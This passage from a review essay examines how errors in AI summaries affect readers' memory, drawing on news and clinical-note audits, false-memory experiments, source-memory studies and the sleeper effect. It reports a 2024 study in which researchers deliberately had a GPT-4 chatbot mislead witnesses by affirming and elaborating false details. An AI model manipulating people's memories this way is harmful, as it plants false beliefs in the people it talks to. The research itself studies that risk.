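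BBC/EBU found significant issues in 45% of the answers, and at least minor ones in 81%. Significant issues appeared in 76% of Gemini's answers, 37% of Copilot's, 36% of ChatGPT's and 30% of Perplexity's. The rate ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters, perhaps partly because some journalists marked more strictly than others.

The 45% figure covers problems that affect memory in very different ways. Sourcing problems were the most common (31% of answers), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). The sourcing problems included answers with no links at all, and a missing link does not in itself give anyone a false memory. Gemini did poorly overall mainly because of its sourcing, while all four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems (18% to 22%).

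Some of Gemini's answers misattribute claims, so readers could credit the wrong source even if they remember the answer accurately. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini attributed several claims to CBC News, but none of its five links led there. Journalists who reviewed Gemini's answers found incorrect or uncheckable attributions in 54% of them.

These rates are for answers assembled from several news articles, so we can't use them to estimate how often an assistant would misreport the clinic evaluation when summarising that one document. The broadcasters also had an interest in the result, since they used the report to call for more control over how AI companies use their journalism.

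In an earlier BBC round, 51% of answers from December 2024 had a significant issue, compared with 37% of the BBC's answers in 2025. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The comparison is rough because the first round had 362 answers and the second had 237, and the BBC had switched from paid to free versions of three of the assistants. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times and did not become more accurate.

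German broadcaster DW's project page, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, says the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No repeat seems to have appeared in 2026. In July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure, which describes assistants from mid-2025.

### What newer models get wrong

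Newer and larger models seem to invent less. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested how well models answered questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. In 75 answers each, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no invented or distorted statements, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash made two and GPT-5 Nano seven. (A model that went wrong in one answer out of 25 would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors in 75.) But on questions about methods, the models often left out the sample size, the country where the study took place and possible errors in the paper, which readers need to know to judge how far a finding extends.

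Good human writers still produce more informative and faithful summaries than AI models, though AI summaries can be slightly more coherent. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The sources included very long documents, sets of documents and texts in many languages. People who did not know which summaries were human ranked the human one above a given model's 66% to 90% of the time. On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence.

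Liu and colleagues also checked individual claims against outside knowledge, because a human writer who adds true background hasn't made a factual error. The human summaries again scored higher. But a true addition can still mislead someone who later has to say what the document contained. When the researchers checked claims against the source alone, the human summaries scored below the models' average in only one of the five collections, science news, where the instructions had invited writers to explain technical terms.

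An audit can miss many errors in clinical notes. A companion study included the three scribes that Fox and colleagues describe and ran the same 142 consultations through each product it tested. Of the 565 resulting notes, 31.3% contained at least one verified failure. The figure falls to 24.8% if invented identity details and dates are excluded, since a patient's record would normally have supplied them. The largest group of failures involved missing or incorrect information about allergies and medication. The study tested finished products, so its figures can't be attributed to a particular language model.

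In three earlier human audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in scribes' notes. Companies often check notes with a second language model, which reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of this check on pairs of notes that differed by a single error. When the researchers had added or altered a detail, the checkers scored the faulty note lower 79% to 94% of the time. For omissions, the rate was only 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%.

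Fox and colleagues think language models often miss omissions because an omission leaves no text to point at. Checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the best version still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions. An audit that relies on asking a language model whether anything is missing will therefore make summaries look more complete than they are.

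Notes written by clinicians are also an imperfect standard. Fox and colleagues checked 98 of them from two public collections against the transcripts and found material discrepancies in every one, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Most of the discrepancies were missing facts, some of which a concise note can reasonably leave out.

There is less evidence about summaries of meetings. The closest study is *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), which examined summaries of dialogues. In these, a model can also attribute a remark to the wrong speaker or distort someone's point of view. When checking the summaries, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were good at finding some kinds of error, but both struggled to spot sentences that changed the meaning of what people said.

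The smaller audits of 2026 add little about current models. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) judged only five out of ten summaries by GPT-4o mini fully correct, and two out of ten by Llama 4 Scout. Each summary covered five search results, and the errors included wrong study numbers. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one person scored 51 summaries of clinical trials. Factual accuracy averaged 2.29 on a scale from one to three. The much newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 had broadly the same profile as GPT-4o.

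It is still unclear whether newer models over-generalise less. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models rated generic scientific claims more highly than both scientists and laypeople did. ChatGPT-5 preferred generics for reporting science, while the people in the study clearly disliked them. This is a reason to expect over-generalisation to continue, but a preference in a survey may not carry over to the summaries a model writes. The newest models in these audits date from early 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones.

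### Why an accuracy score doesn't predict false memories

Suppose two summaries of the clinic report each contain 20 statements. One makes four absurd errors about minor details, such as giving 1066 as the year a clinic opened. The other makes one error, the claim that the scheme cut waiting times. In an audit, the first would score 80% and the second 95%.

An error becomes a lasting false belief only if the reader doesn't notice that it's wrong and then remembers it. Say she misses an absurd error 10% of the time and remembers 20% of minor details a month later. The four absurd errors in the first summary then leave her with 4 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.08 false beliefs on average. If she misses the plausible error in the second summary 80% of the time and remembers 50% of the main points, it leaves her with 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, five times as many. The chances of missing an error are made up, but the chances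 of remembering are close to what Sacripante and colleagues found for details and gist a month after people heard the bicycle story.

In one answer from the news audit, ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 disasters but had enough information to investigate only 29 in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. Both of ChatGPT's numbers are in the source, so someone checking each one separately might miss the error. But a reader would come away believing that climate change had worsened about one disaster in nine, when it had worsened about six in seven of those investigated in detail.

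Grading errors by seriousness only partly solves this problem. Fox and colleagues graded missing facts by medical importance, and the journalists in the news audit separated significant issues from minor ones. Neither scale measures how believable an error would look to someone who doesn't have the source open.

Audits also can't show whether readers notice an error, believe it or remember it later. BBC/EBU cite BBC research in which just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. But we can't tell from these answers which errors people would catch.

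## Experiments on memory after a misleading AI summary

To find out which errors people catch and which they later mistake for memories, researchers have to show people false information and test them afterwards. A group at the MIT Media Lab, working with Elizabeth Loftus, began doing this with AI systems in 2024. When the group went on to test summaries, it found a slight effect that may have been due to chance. But in a second experiment on summaries, reported in September 2026 by a team from Georgetown University and the University of Washington, people who read a wrong detail were barely half as likely to get it right as people who read the correct one.

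### A chatbot that questioned witnesses

The MIT group's first experiment was about police interviews. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery at a shop, followed by a short game of Pac-Man. Fifty people then went on without questioning, while the other 150 answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed something false. One was about a security camera in front of the shop "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. Of the 150, 50 answered on a survey form, 50 answered a chatbot that read the same questions from a script, and 50 answered a chatbot that used the language model GPT-4 to comment on each reply.

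The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to mislead people. When someone accepted a false detail, the chatbot confirmed that the answer fitted the evidence and usually elaborated. One person wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this answer did not match the records and that only a small percentage of people had noticed the tattoo. The person later reported having seen it.

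Everyone then answered 25 questions about the video on a scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", and did so again a week later. Chan and colleagues counted any answer on the "yes" side to one of the five critical questions as a false memory. The table shows false memories as a percentage of all answers to the critical questions.

| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8 | 20.4 |
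| Survey | 21.6 | 29.2 |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4 | 36.8 |

On the same day, the GPT-4 chatbot produced significantly more false memories than the survey or the scripted chatbot, which did not differ significantly from each other. The feedback therefore seems to have mattered more than the chat format. The 36.4% is a share of answers (an average of 1.82 out of five per person), so the share of people with at least one false memory may be larger.

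The number of false memories hardly changed over the week in the two chatbot groups, and Chan and colleagues suggest that false memories from chatbots may be more stable than others. But the number nearly doubled among people who had not been questioned before the first test. The GPT-4 group still had more false memories than they did, but the gap shrank from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4. The first test may have caused some of the rise, since everyone who took it answered questions about the false details, including the tattoo.

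The confidence results are also harder to interpret than they look. Chan and colleagues report that confidence in false memories was about twice as high after the GPT-4 chat as with no questioning (1.02 compared with 0.475, on a scale from 0 to 3), and that the GPT-4 group was still more confident a week later (1.12 compared with 0.684). Under their scoring, any answer that counted as a false memory earned at least one point, so an average of 0.475 must include zeros for people who had no false memories. A group's average would therefore rise if more of its members had a false memory, even if none of them felt surer of it.

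The survey is a better guide to what an ordinary summary might do, because people came across each false detail once, in passing, and a summary doesn't question readers or praise them for agreeing with it. The survey added about 11 points on the day and nine after a week.

### An article followed by a summary or a conversation

The MIT group's next experiment is closer to the case of the manager and the clinic report, because some participants read a text and then an AI summary of it. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), again including Loftus, tested 180 people in *Slip Through the Chat*. Hedrih (2026) describes the procedure in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. Each person read one of three articles, about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK, and then did a short unrelated task. The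 researchers divided them at random into five groups of 36, with 12 people per article in each group. One group received nothing more, two read a GPT-4o summary of the article, and two discussed the article with a GPT-4o chatbot. In each pair, one group got an honest version and the other got a misleading version that mixed false points with true ones.

Everyone then answered 15 questions, each about whether a point had appeared in the original article. Ten of the points were in the article and five were lures. People could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and they rated their confidence each time. Someone who knew that a claim came only from the summary could say "no", and someone with no idea did not have to guess.

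People who had talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most lures and recognised the fewest real points. According to the paper's abstract, the misleading summary also "increased false memory occurrence", while misleading chats led to "significantly higher rates". Hedrih reports that people who read the misleading summary had slightly more false memories than the control group and the honest groups, but that the difference was too small to rule out chance. Both statements can be true, but on Hedrih's account the experiment did not establish that a misleading summary alone gives people false memories.

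The result is evidence against a large effect under these conditions, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest one, so it also doesn't show that summaries are harmless. In the older research, misled people scored on average about three-quarters of a standard deviation below the others. A simple comparison of two groups of 36 would detect an effect that large about nine times in ten, but an effect half that size only about one time in three. Adjusting for comparisons between several pairs of groups would lower both figures.

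Hedrih reports that people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were also less confident in their correct memories than people in the honest groups, and had the lowest confidence of all the groups that used AI. In Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie it can make you believe it*, Pataranutaporn says more broadly that people who received misleading summaries or chats retained less of the real information and felt less sure of what they did recall. But Hedrih says the loss of real information among people who read misleading summaries was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that people remembered less and felt less confident is clearer for chats than for summaries.

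In the robbery experiment, by contrast, confidence in true memories did not differ significantly between the groups. Contradicting part of an article may make people doubt the rest of it, but neither experiment tested this explanation.

### A car crash and an edited summary

In the MIT experiment, people read the summary minutes after the article, when they could still compare the two. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) left a gap of one to two days. They first audited AI summaries of a video, then tested how an error in such a summary affected people who had watched the video.

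The researchers used two 25-second clips made with the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. In both, a red car drives up to a junction, turns right and hits a pedestrian, who gets up and meets the driver. The main difference is that one junction has a stop sign and the other a yield sign. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that the researchers had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarise both clips five times, making 20 summaries. They told the models to write at least 300 words of factual, neutral description without speculation.

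Every summary contained between 7 and 21 errors. The researchers had listed 19 central details in advance, and on average the summaries omitted 51.6% of them. Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. At least one central detail was wrong in 65% of the summaries, and 60% included additions such as extra vehicles or pedestrians. According to one summary, the pedestrian never entered the road.

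These failures are striking, but 20 summaries of two nearly identical clips are a very small sample. A model that can't make out the collision in one clip will probably miss it in the other, and again on each repeat. The task also differs from summarising a report, because the model has to work out what happened from moving images before it can describe it. These results are therefore not a reason to expect an AI summary of the clinic evaluation to leave out the main finding 95% of the time.

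For the memory experiment, the researchers recruited adults in the United States through the online platform Prolific. According to *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (Khusainov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study, 360 people started, 331 completed both sessions, and 328 remained after attention checks. Each participant watched one of the clips, then 24 to 48 hours later read a summary and answered 12 questions about the original video, each with two possible answers.

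The researchers put the wrong sign in the misleading summaries themselves. They chose one of ChatGPT's better summaries, removed sentences about details that differed between the clips and inserted passages from other AI summaries, so some people read about the sign they had seen and others about the wrong one. The researchers also told some people that an AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had.

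Of those who read about the right sign, 83.6% answered the sign question correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read about the wrong one. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. If the two groups were about the same size, a group guessing at random could easily score as low as 44.8%, though SmarterArticles points out that this is worse than a coin toss. People averaged 91.4% on the other 11 questions.

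Labelling the summary as AI-written made no significant difference. Among people who read about the wrong sign, 46.3% of those who thought an AI had written the summary answered correctly, compared with 43.4% of those who thought a person had. The researchers also found no significant link with people's trust in AI or how often they used chatbots. Neuroscience News, in *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), concludes that knowing an AI wrote the summary gave people no protection, but that conclusion is too strong. If the misled readers split evenly, only about 80 saw each label, so the results are compatible with anything from the AI label lowering accuracy by 12 percentage points to raising it by 18.

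The experiment tested the effect of one plausible error, so it can't show how often the errors that AI systems make unprompted would have the same effect. SmarterArticles acknowledges this but argues that it matters less than it seems, because the audit showed that errors of exactly this kind are routine. Wrong details were common in the audit, but the most common failure was omission, and the experiment tested a substitution. Researchers often use an account that merely leaves out a detail as the harmless comparison, as in the 1978 experiment with the skis and the shovel. A person who had watched a car hit someone might also notice at once that a summary left out the collision.

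### How the scores could arise with no memory changed

Neuroscience News writes that misleading summaries can "rewrite" episodic memory (memory of events a person has experienced), and SmarterArticles writes that a wrong summary can "overwrite" a memory. However, we would expect the same two scores if no one's memory of the sign had changed. As McCloskey and Zaragoza argued about the classic experiments, people who never stored a detail can adopt whatever they read later.

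Suppose that 28.4% of the people in each group remember the sign and answer correctly, whichever summary they read. The other 71.6% don't remember it. Suppose that 77.1% of these choose the sign mentioned in the summary, and that the remaining 22.9% choose the other one. The scores are then:

- after an accurate summary, 28.4 + (71.6 × 0.771) = 83.6%
- after a misleading summary, 28.4 + (71.6 × 0.229) = 44.8%

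The figure of 28.4% is calculated from the two scores, 83.6% after an accurate summary and 44.8% after a misleading one. People who remember the sign are right after either summary. The rest follow the summary equally often whether it is accurate or misleading, so the percentages of them who are right in the two cases add up to 100. The scores therefore add up to 100 plus the percentage who remember the sign, because those people are counted in both. The sum is 128.4, so 28.4% remember it.

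Some people who pick the sign in the summary will be guessing rather than relying on the summary. If people who neither remember the sign nor rely on the summary choose at random, then 38.8 people in 100 rely on the summary and 32.8 guess, as the top half of the table shows. The bottom half shows different assumptions that produce the same two scores, but under which the misleading summary does change people's answers.

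| Out of 100 people | Summary | Answer from memory | Go by the summary | Guess (half are right) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4 remember the sign | Accurate | 28.4 | 38.8 | 32.8 | 83.6 |
| | Misleading | 28.4 | 38.8 | 32.8 | 44.8 |
| | None | 28.4 | – | 71.6 | 64.2 |
| 50 remember the sign | Accurate | 50 | 17.2 | 32.8 | 83.6 |
| | Misleading | 28.4 | 38.8 | 32.8 | 44.8 |
| | None | 50 | – | 50 | 75 |

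In the bottom half, 21.6 people who would otherwise have answered from memory follow the misleading summary instead. Even this would not prove that the summary overwrote their memories, because the scores would be the same if the memories were blocked or if people decided to trust the summary.

A group that read no summary would have helped distinguish these possibilities, because it would score about 64% under the first set of assumptions and 75% under the second. The study seems to have had no such group. The abstract compares misleading summaries only with accurate ones, and everyone in the design Khusainov describes read one or the other.

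Without that group, we also can't tell how much of the 38.8-point gap is harm from the misleading summary. Part of the gap must be help from the accurate summary if it reminded people of the sign or told them what it was. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment with a spoken summary of a crash film, people did better on details the summary repeated correctly than on details it got wrong, and help from the correct details made up about a third of that gap. If the same were true here, a group without a summary would have scored about 70%, and the misleading summary would have lowered scores by about 25 points. This is a rough estimate because the two experiments used different films, tests and delays. Neuroscience News describes recall accuracy as nearly halved, but that comparison uses people who had just read the right answer as the baseline.

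SmarterArticles cites the high scores on other questions as evidence that people remembered the video but had replaced one detail with the version they read. For example, 96.6% knew that the scene took place in daytime, which the summary did not mention. But people can remember that a scene took place in daytime without ever having noticed a road sign. Fewer than half of the viewers in the 1978 study drew the right sign on a sketch, so it's plausible that only 28% could remember the sign a day or two after a 25-second clip.

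McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test, with a third sign in place of the one in the misleading summary, could settle part of the question.

The result still matters in practice, because a witness who never noticed the sign and got it from a summary would give the same false testimony as one whose memory had changed. But the remedy would depend on the cause. If people mostly don't remember the detail, they would need to check the video again. If they do remember it but defer to the summary, asking them to write down what they remember before they read the summary might be enough.

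### Why the two experiments may differ

The experiments on summaries differ in so many ways that their results don't contradict each other.

| | Pataranutaporn and colleagues | Sim, Eiger and Kohno |
|---|---|---|
| Original material | Article | 25-second video |
| Gap before the summary | Short unrelated task | 24 to 48 hours |
| Memory test | Straight after the summary | Straight after the summary |
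| False details tested | Five | One |
| Possible answers | Yes, no or unsure | Stop sign or yield sign |
| Comparison | No summary, or an honest one | Accurate summary |
| People | 36 per group | 328 in total |
| After a misleading summary | Slightly more false memories, possibly by chance | 44.8% correct, compared with 83.6% |

The delay between the source and the summary probably matters most. In the 1978 traffic-sign experiments, a false suggestion misled people more when they met it long after the slides and just before the test. Sim, Eiger and Kohno used the same timing. Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave people the summary while the article was fresh in their minds, so they had a better chance of noticing a conflict between the two.

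The test format may have widened the difference. Someone who remembered nothing about the sign had to choose between two answers, and the summary gave them a reason to prefer one. On the MIT test, the same person could have answered "unsure", which is not a false memory. Also, only the MIT experiment included people who had read no summary. The other experiment compared a misleading summary with an accurate one, so the effect of the misleading one would look bigger if the accurate one helped people remember, even if misleading summaries did the same harm in both experiments.

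The larger sample made the effect far easier to detect but could not have inflated its average size. The car-crash experiment leaves a different uncertainty because it used only one false detail. A road sign in a short clip may be unusually easy to miss, and a single critical question cannot show whether other details would have given a similar result. The MIT experiment used five lures across three articles, so its result depends less on any one item.

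If the source-monitoring account is right, the effect should have been larger in the MIT experiment, where both sources were text, but it was smaller. The difference in delay alone could have outweighed any effect of the material, so this comparison is a weak test of the account.

The manager who reads a report on Monday and an AI summary on Thursday has a written original, as in the MIT experiment, but a longer delay than in either study. *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) used a design closer to her situation to test safeguards against errors in AI-generated police reports. In that study, 432 people first read an accurate text about a domestic-violence incident and continued after 24 hours. A person choosing between two signs has to pick one, but a manager whose colleague asks "What did the report find?"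 has to answer without being shown any options, and could leave out the number of clinics altogether.

### When an AI summary improves recall

People can learn more from an accurate AI summary than from a human-written text. In the first experiment in *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), 193 people read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and then answered factual questions about it. Some read a text adapted from an expert blog post, and others read a GPT-4o summary of about 500 words. Those who read the AI summary answered more questions correctly.

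The second experiment had about 1,900 participants, chosen to resemble the US population in age, education, income and other respects. It used Wikipedia articles instead of the blog post and added another event, the Third World Liberation Front student protests. People again scored higher after reading the AI summaries, whether or not they knew that an AI had written them. The advantage held across levels of education, income and digital literacy, and also when the summaries were politically biased.

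Karell and colleagues suggest that language models write in a clear, familiar style that may make facts easier to recall. But the first experiment gave the AI summary a considerable advantage. The researchers had ChatGPT write five factual questions based on the expert text. In a separate session, they gave it the questions and answers and told it to write an overview that would allow readers to answer the questions. The expert text contained the same answers, but its writers had not organised it around the test. Giving ChatGPT the answers also made invented facts less likely. The experiment therefore shows that a readable summary containing the right facts can help people learn them, but not how people would fare with a summary that ChatGPT wrote without being given the questions.

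People in these experiments also read the summary instead of another text. They are like a manager who reads only the summary of the clinic report, except that someone has made sure the summary contains the facts she will need.

Skilled readers may do worse with an AI summary than with the original. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on how AI affects people, describes a 2025 study by Etkin and colleagues. People with strong comprehension skills understood a text less accurately when they read an AI summary of it than when they read the text itself. Etkin and colleagues thought the summaries might have left out details critical to understanding the text. Skilled readers would have picked up these details from the original, so they lose more when a summary omits them.

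These results are compatible with those of Karell and colleagues, who tested facts that the AI summary had to include, whereas Etkin and colleagues' explanation concerns details that a summary leaves out. Readers of the same summary could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other. A manager who read only "The scheme cut waiting times" could easily say what the scheme did to waiting times, and might answer faster than someone who had read the whole report, but she could not say in how many of the five clinics it had worked.

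## Remembering whether a claim came from the document or the AI

A manager who has read both the clinic report and its summary may be sure that she read "The scheme cut waiting times" somewhere. If she also remembers that it was in the summary, she knows to check the report before repeating it. Most memory tests can't show whether people remember where they read a claim. For example, someone who answered "no" to a false point on the MIT group's test may have remembered reading it in the summary, or may not have remembered it at all.

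In a test of source memory, people identify where each item came from. In *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory*, people acting as jurors followed a trial and then an online deliberation that included false statements about the trial. They later read 24 statements and said whether each had come from the trial only, the deliberation only, both or neither. Eight of the statements were new, to detect people who found everything familiar.

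Source tests also allow a stricter count of false memories. In *Proneness to false memory generation predicts pseudoscientific belief endorsement*, people saw pictures, read inaccurate descriptions of them and took a memory test. Then they said what each answer was based on. The researchers counted a false memory as "robust" only if someone chose the false detail and claimed to have seen it in the pictures.

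### Telling one's own ideas from an AI's

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested source memory in people who had worked with a chatbot. They gave 184 people in the US and the UK eight problems each, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. Participants came up with five ideas per problem, in a few keywords, and later wrote a sentence explaining each idea. They did half of each task alone and half with a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 mini. With the chatbot, they had to paste in its words and could edit them only by deleting.

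About six days later, people took a memory test that they had not known was coming. They saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. The table shows the estimated percentage of correct answers.

| How people had worked | Source of the idea | Source of the sentence |
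|---|---|---|
| Own idea, own sentence | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| AI idea, AI sentence | 79.3 | 89.2 |
| Own idea, AI sentence | 64.0 | 80.0 |
| AI idea, own sentence | 37.7 | 79.0 |

When people had put an AI's idea into their own words, they identified its source correctly only 37.7% of the time, which is worse than chance, and claimed the idea as their own 62% of the time. When they had worked alone, they were correct 92.4% of the time. Zindulka and colleagues describe this as a 95% drop in the odds of a correct answer, from about 12 to 1 to about 0.6 to 1, which is a much larger drop than the fall in accuracy.

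These percentages come from a statistical model and may overstate how well people remembered. Overall, people identified the source of their sentences correctly 72.8% of the time, which is lower than any of the model's four estimates for sentences. They also mistook new sentences for familiar ones about 39% of the time when the sentences concerned a problem they had worked on. This happened even though the researchers had made the new sentences distinctive by including a proper name, such as that of an invented product.

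People were somewhat overconfident. At the end, their estimates of how many answers they had got right averaged 1.12 times their actual scores for ideas and 1.06 times for sentences. Their confidence in single answers is more worrying. In the two mixed workflows, they rated their confidence about the source of an idea at about 80 out of 100, and it was hardly any higher when they were right than when they were wrong, so it was almost no help in judging whether an answer was correct.

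### Separating memory from guessing

A correct answer on a source test can be a lucky guess, so Zindulka and colleagues also used a multinomial processing tree, a model that breaks each answer into steps and estimates how often people take each one. First, a person either recognises an item or doesn't. If they recognise it, they either remember its source or guess, and their guesses may favour one source. The new items help to reveal this preference, because any source that people give for something they never saw must be a guess.

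If *s* is the chance of remembering the source of a recognised item and *g* is the chance of guessing the source correctly when it isn't remembered, the chance of naming the right source is *s* + (1 − *s*) × *g*.

The following example uses invented figures. Suppose people read the clinic report and its summary, with 100 claims appearing only in the report and another 100 only in the summary. They recognise 80 of each and remember the source of half of those. They guess the source of the other half, choosing the report three times out of four.

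| 100 claims (invented figures) | Not recognised | Source remembered | Right guess | Wrong guess | Correct, of those recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the report | 20 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 70 of 80 (87.5%) |
| Only in the summary | 20 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 50 of 80 (62.5%) |

People remember a claim's source equally often whether it came from the report or the summary. They give more right answers for the report's claims only because they tend to guess "report" when they don't remember. This habit also leads them to credit the report with 30 claims that only the summary made.

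From the real data, Zindulka and colleagues estimated that people recognised 86% of their work. People remembered the source of 39% of the ideas they recognised and 62% of the sentences. When they had to guess, they chose AI 43% of the time for ideas and 60% for sentences. They may have remembered the source of ideas less often partly because the test showed them their sentences again but not their original keywords.

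The model gives each person a single average across all four ways of working, so it can't show that using AI weakened anyone's source memory. It also treats the guess about where an idea came from as unrelated to the answer about the sentence, which is doubtful. People who have forgotten an idea's source could reasonably assume that it was the same as the sentence's. They would be right if they had worked in one way throughout and wrong if they had mixed two, which would help produce the pattern in the results. Zindulka and colleagues did find that the two answers about the same item were closely linked, so closely that a joint model failed to reproduce the link. They recommend consistent workflows to support memory, but consistency may only make this assumption correct more often.

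Participants could also have used writing style to reach the right answer. More than half (58.2%) said that tone, grammar or spelling had sometimes helped them to decide. Zindulka and colleagues counter that people usually do little better than chance at identifying AI-written text, whereas these participants were right about their sentences at least 79% of the time. But people can recognise their own writing more easily than they can tell whether a stranger's text was written by AI.

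### Telling a document from its summary

The people in this study were trying to tell their own ideas from an AI's. Someone who thinks of an idea may later remember the effort, but a manager who reads a report and a summary has no such effort to remember, because she wrote neither. So the 37.7% figure doesn't measure how often she would credit the report with a claim from the summary. Zindulka and colleagues list summarising among the tasks that still need testing, and suspect that it may blur the boundary between people's own contributions and the AI's even further.

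No published experiment appears to have given people a document and an AI summary of it, then asked them which one each claim came from. Sharma and colleagues ran a proper source test with a spoken summary, but the original was a film rather than a document.

Profeti and Pinzauti (2026) ran an experiment on articles and AI summaries with 36 people for their master's thesis, *The Product Manager and the AI Buffer*. The odds of choosing a false answer were nearly six times as high when the summary was a set of bullet points as when it was a single paragraph. Profeti and Pinzauti interpret this as a sign of a greater risk of source confusion. However, choosing a false answer doesn't show where a person thinks it came from, and with so few people the size of the effect is very uncertain.

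Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) tested memory for sources in *Who—or What—Told You?*, but each claim came from only one source. They told 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz, then showed them 84 trivia statements on mock-ups of six websites. Three of the sites, such as ChatGPT, had AI-written content, and three, such as Wikipedia, had human authors. In a surprise test, people had to say which site each statement had come from.

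Metzger and colleagues also used the wrong answers to estimate how often people remembered the type of source after forgetting the site. Someone who had forgotten that a fact came from ChatGPT but remembered that it came from an AI would pick another AI site, such as Gemini, rather than Wikipedia. The estimate was 12% for human-written sites and zero for AI sites, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points for AI.

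People recognised the statements well, so they had been paying attention to the content, but they remembered the exact site only 1% of the time for AI sites and 5% for human ones. Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have ignored sources altogether, in which case the result is weak evidence about AI in particular. The statements also had no explicit AI labels. A manager reading a report for work would presumably pay more attention to where she was reading it than someone preparing for an imaginary quiz.

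### When a message outlasts the doubts about it

Forgetting a source matters more if the source was a reason for doubt. In the sleeper effect, a message becomes more persuasive over time because people stop connecting it with their reason for distrusting it (the "discounting cue"). Carl Hovland and colleagues named the effect in 1949, after studying American soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who had not was larger after nine weeks than after five days.

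Hovland's group first thought the soldiers had forgotten who made the film. But in a later experiment by Hovland and Weiss, most people could still name the source when asked. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed that people remember both the message and its source, but no longer think of the source when the message comes to mind.

Other researchers struggled to find the effect. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, describe seven tests by Gillig and Greenwald, with 656 people in total, none of which showed a real rise in persuasion. The team then ran 17 experiments. Twice they found an effect that disappeared when they repeated the experiment. They had more success when people picked out the important arguments, saw the discounting cue after the message and immediately rated how trustworthy the source was. In the last experiment, people read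 an argument against a four-day working week. Six weeks later, agreement had risen among those who had read the argument before a note undermining it, but not among those who had read the note first.

Pratkanis and colleagues explain this by saying that the message and the note push opinion in opposite directions, and that their effects fade at different speeds. In a made-up example, the message raises a reader's support by ten points and the note lowers it by ten, so support doesn't appear to change at first. If six weeks later the message still adds four points and the note subtracts only one, support is three points higher than it was at the start.

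Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 data sets. After people received a discounting cue (a reason to distrust the message), persuasion rose by an average of 0.08 standard deviations over time. The opinions of people who had read no message rose by the same amount, so overall there was no absolute sleeper effect, which requires a larger rise than people show without any message. There was only a relative effect, meaning that people who had been given a reason to trust the message, such as a credible source, became less persuaded over time (by 0.21), while those who had received a discounting cue did not. Persuasion rose by about 0.25 when the cue came after the message and people had good reason or opportunity to think about it, for example because the topic affected them. A rise of that size would move a typical person from the middle of a group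 to about the 60th percentile.

The type of cue also seemed to matter. Persuasion rose by 0.22 after an explicit statement that the message was false, and by 0.02 after information that its source was unreliable. This comparison favours the explicit statements, because they always came last. When researchers named the unreliable source last, the rise was 0.09, small enough to be due to chance. The effect was also larger in studies where fewer people could recall the cue, although only 11 data sets reported this. In the experiment on the four-day week, about 8% of people could recall the cue after six weeks.

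### Whether people could forget an AI label in the same way

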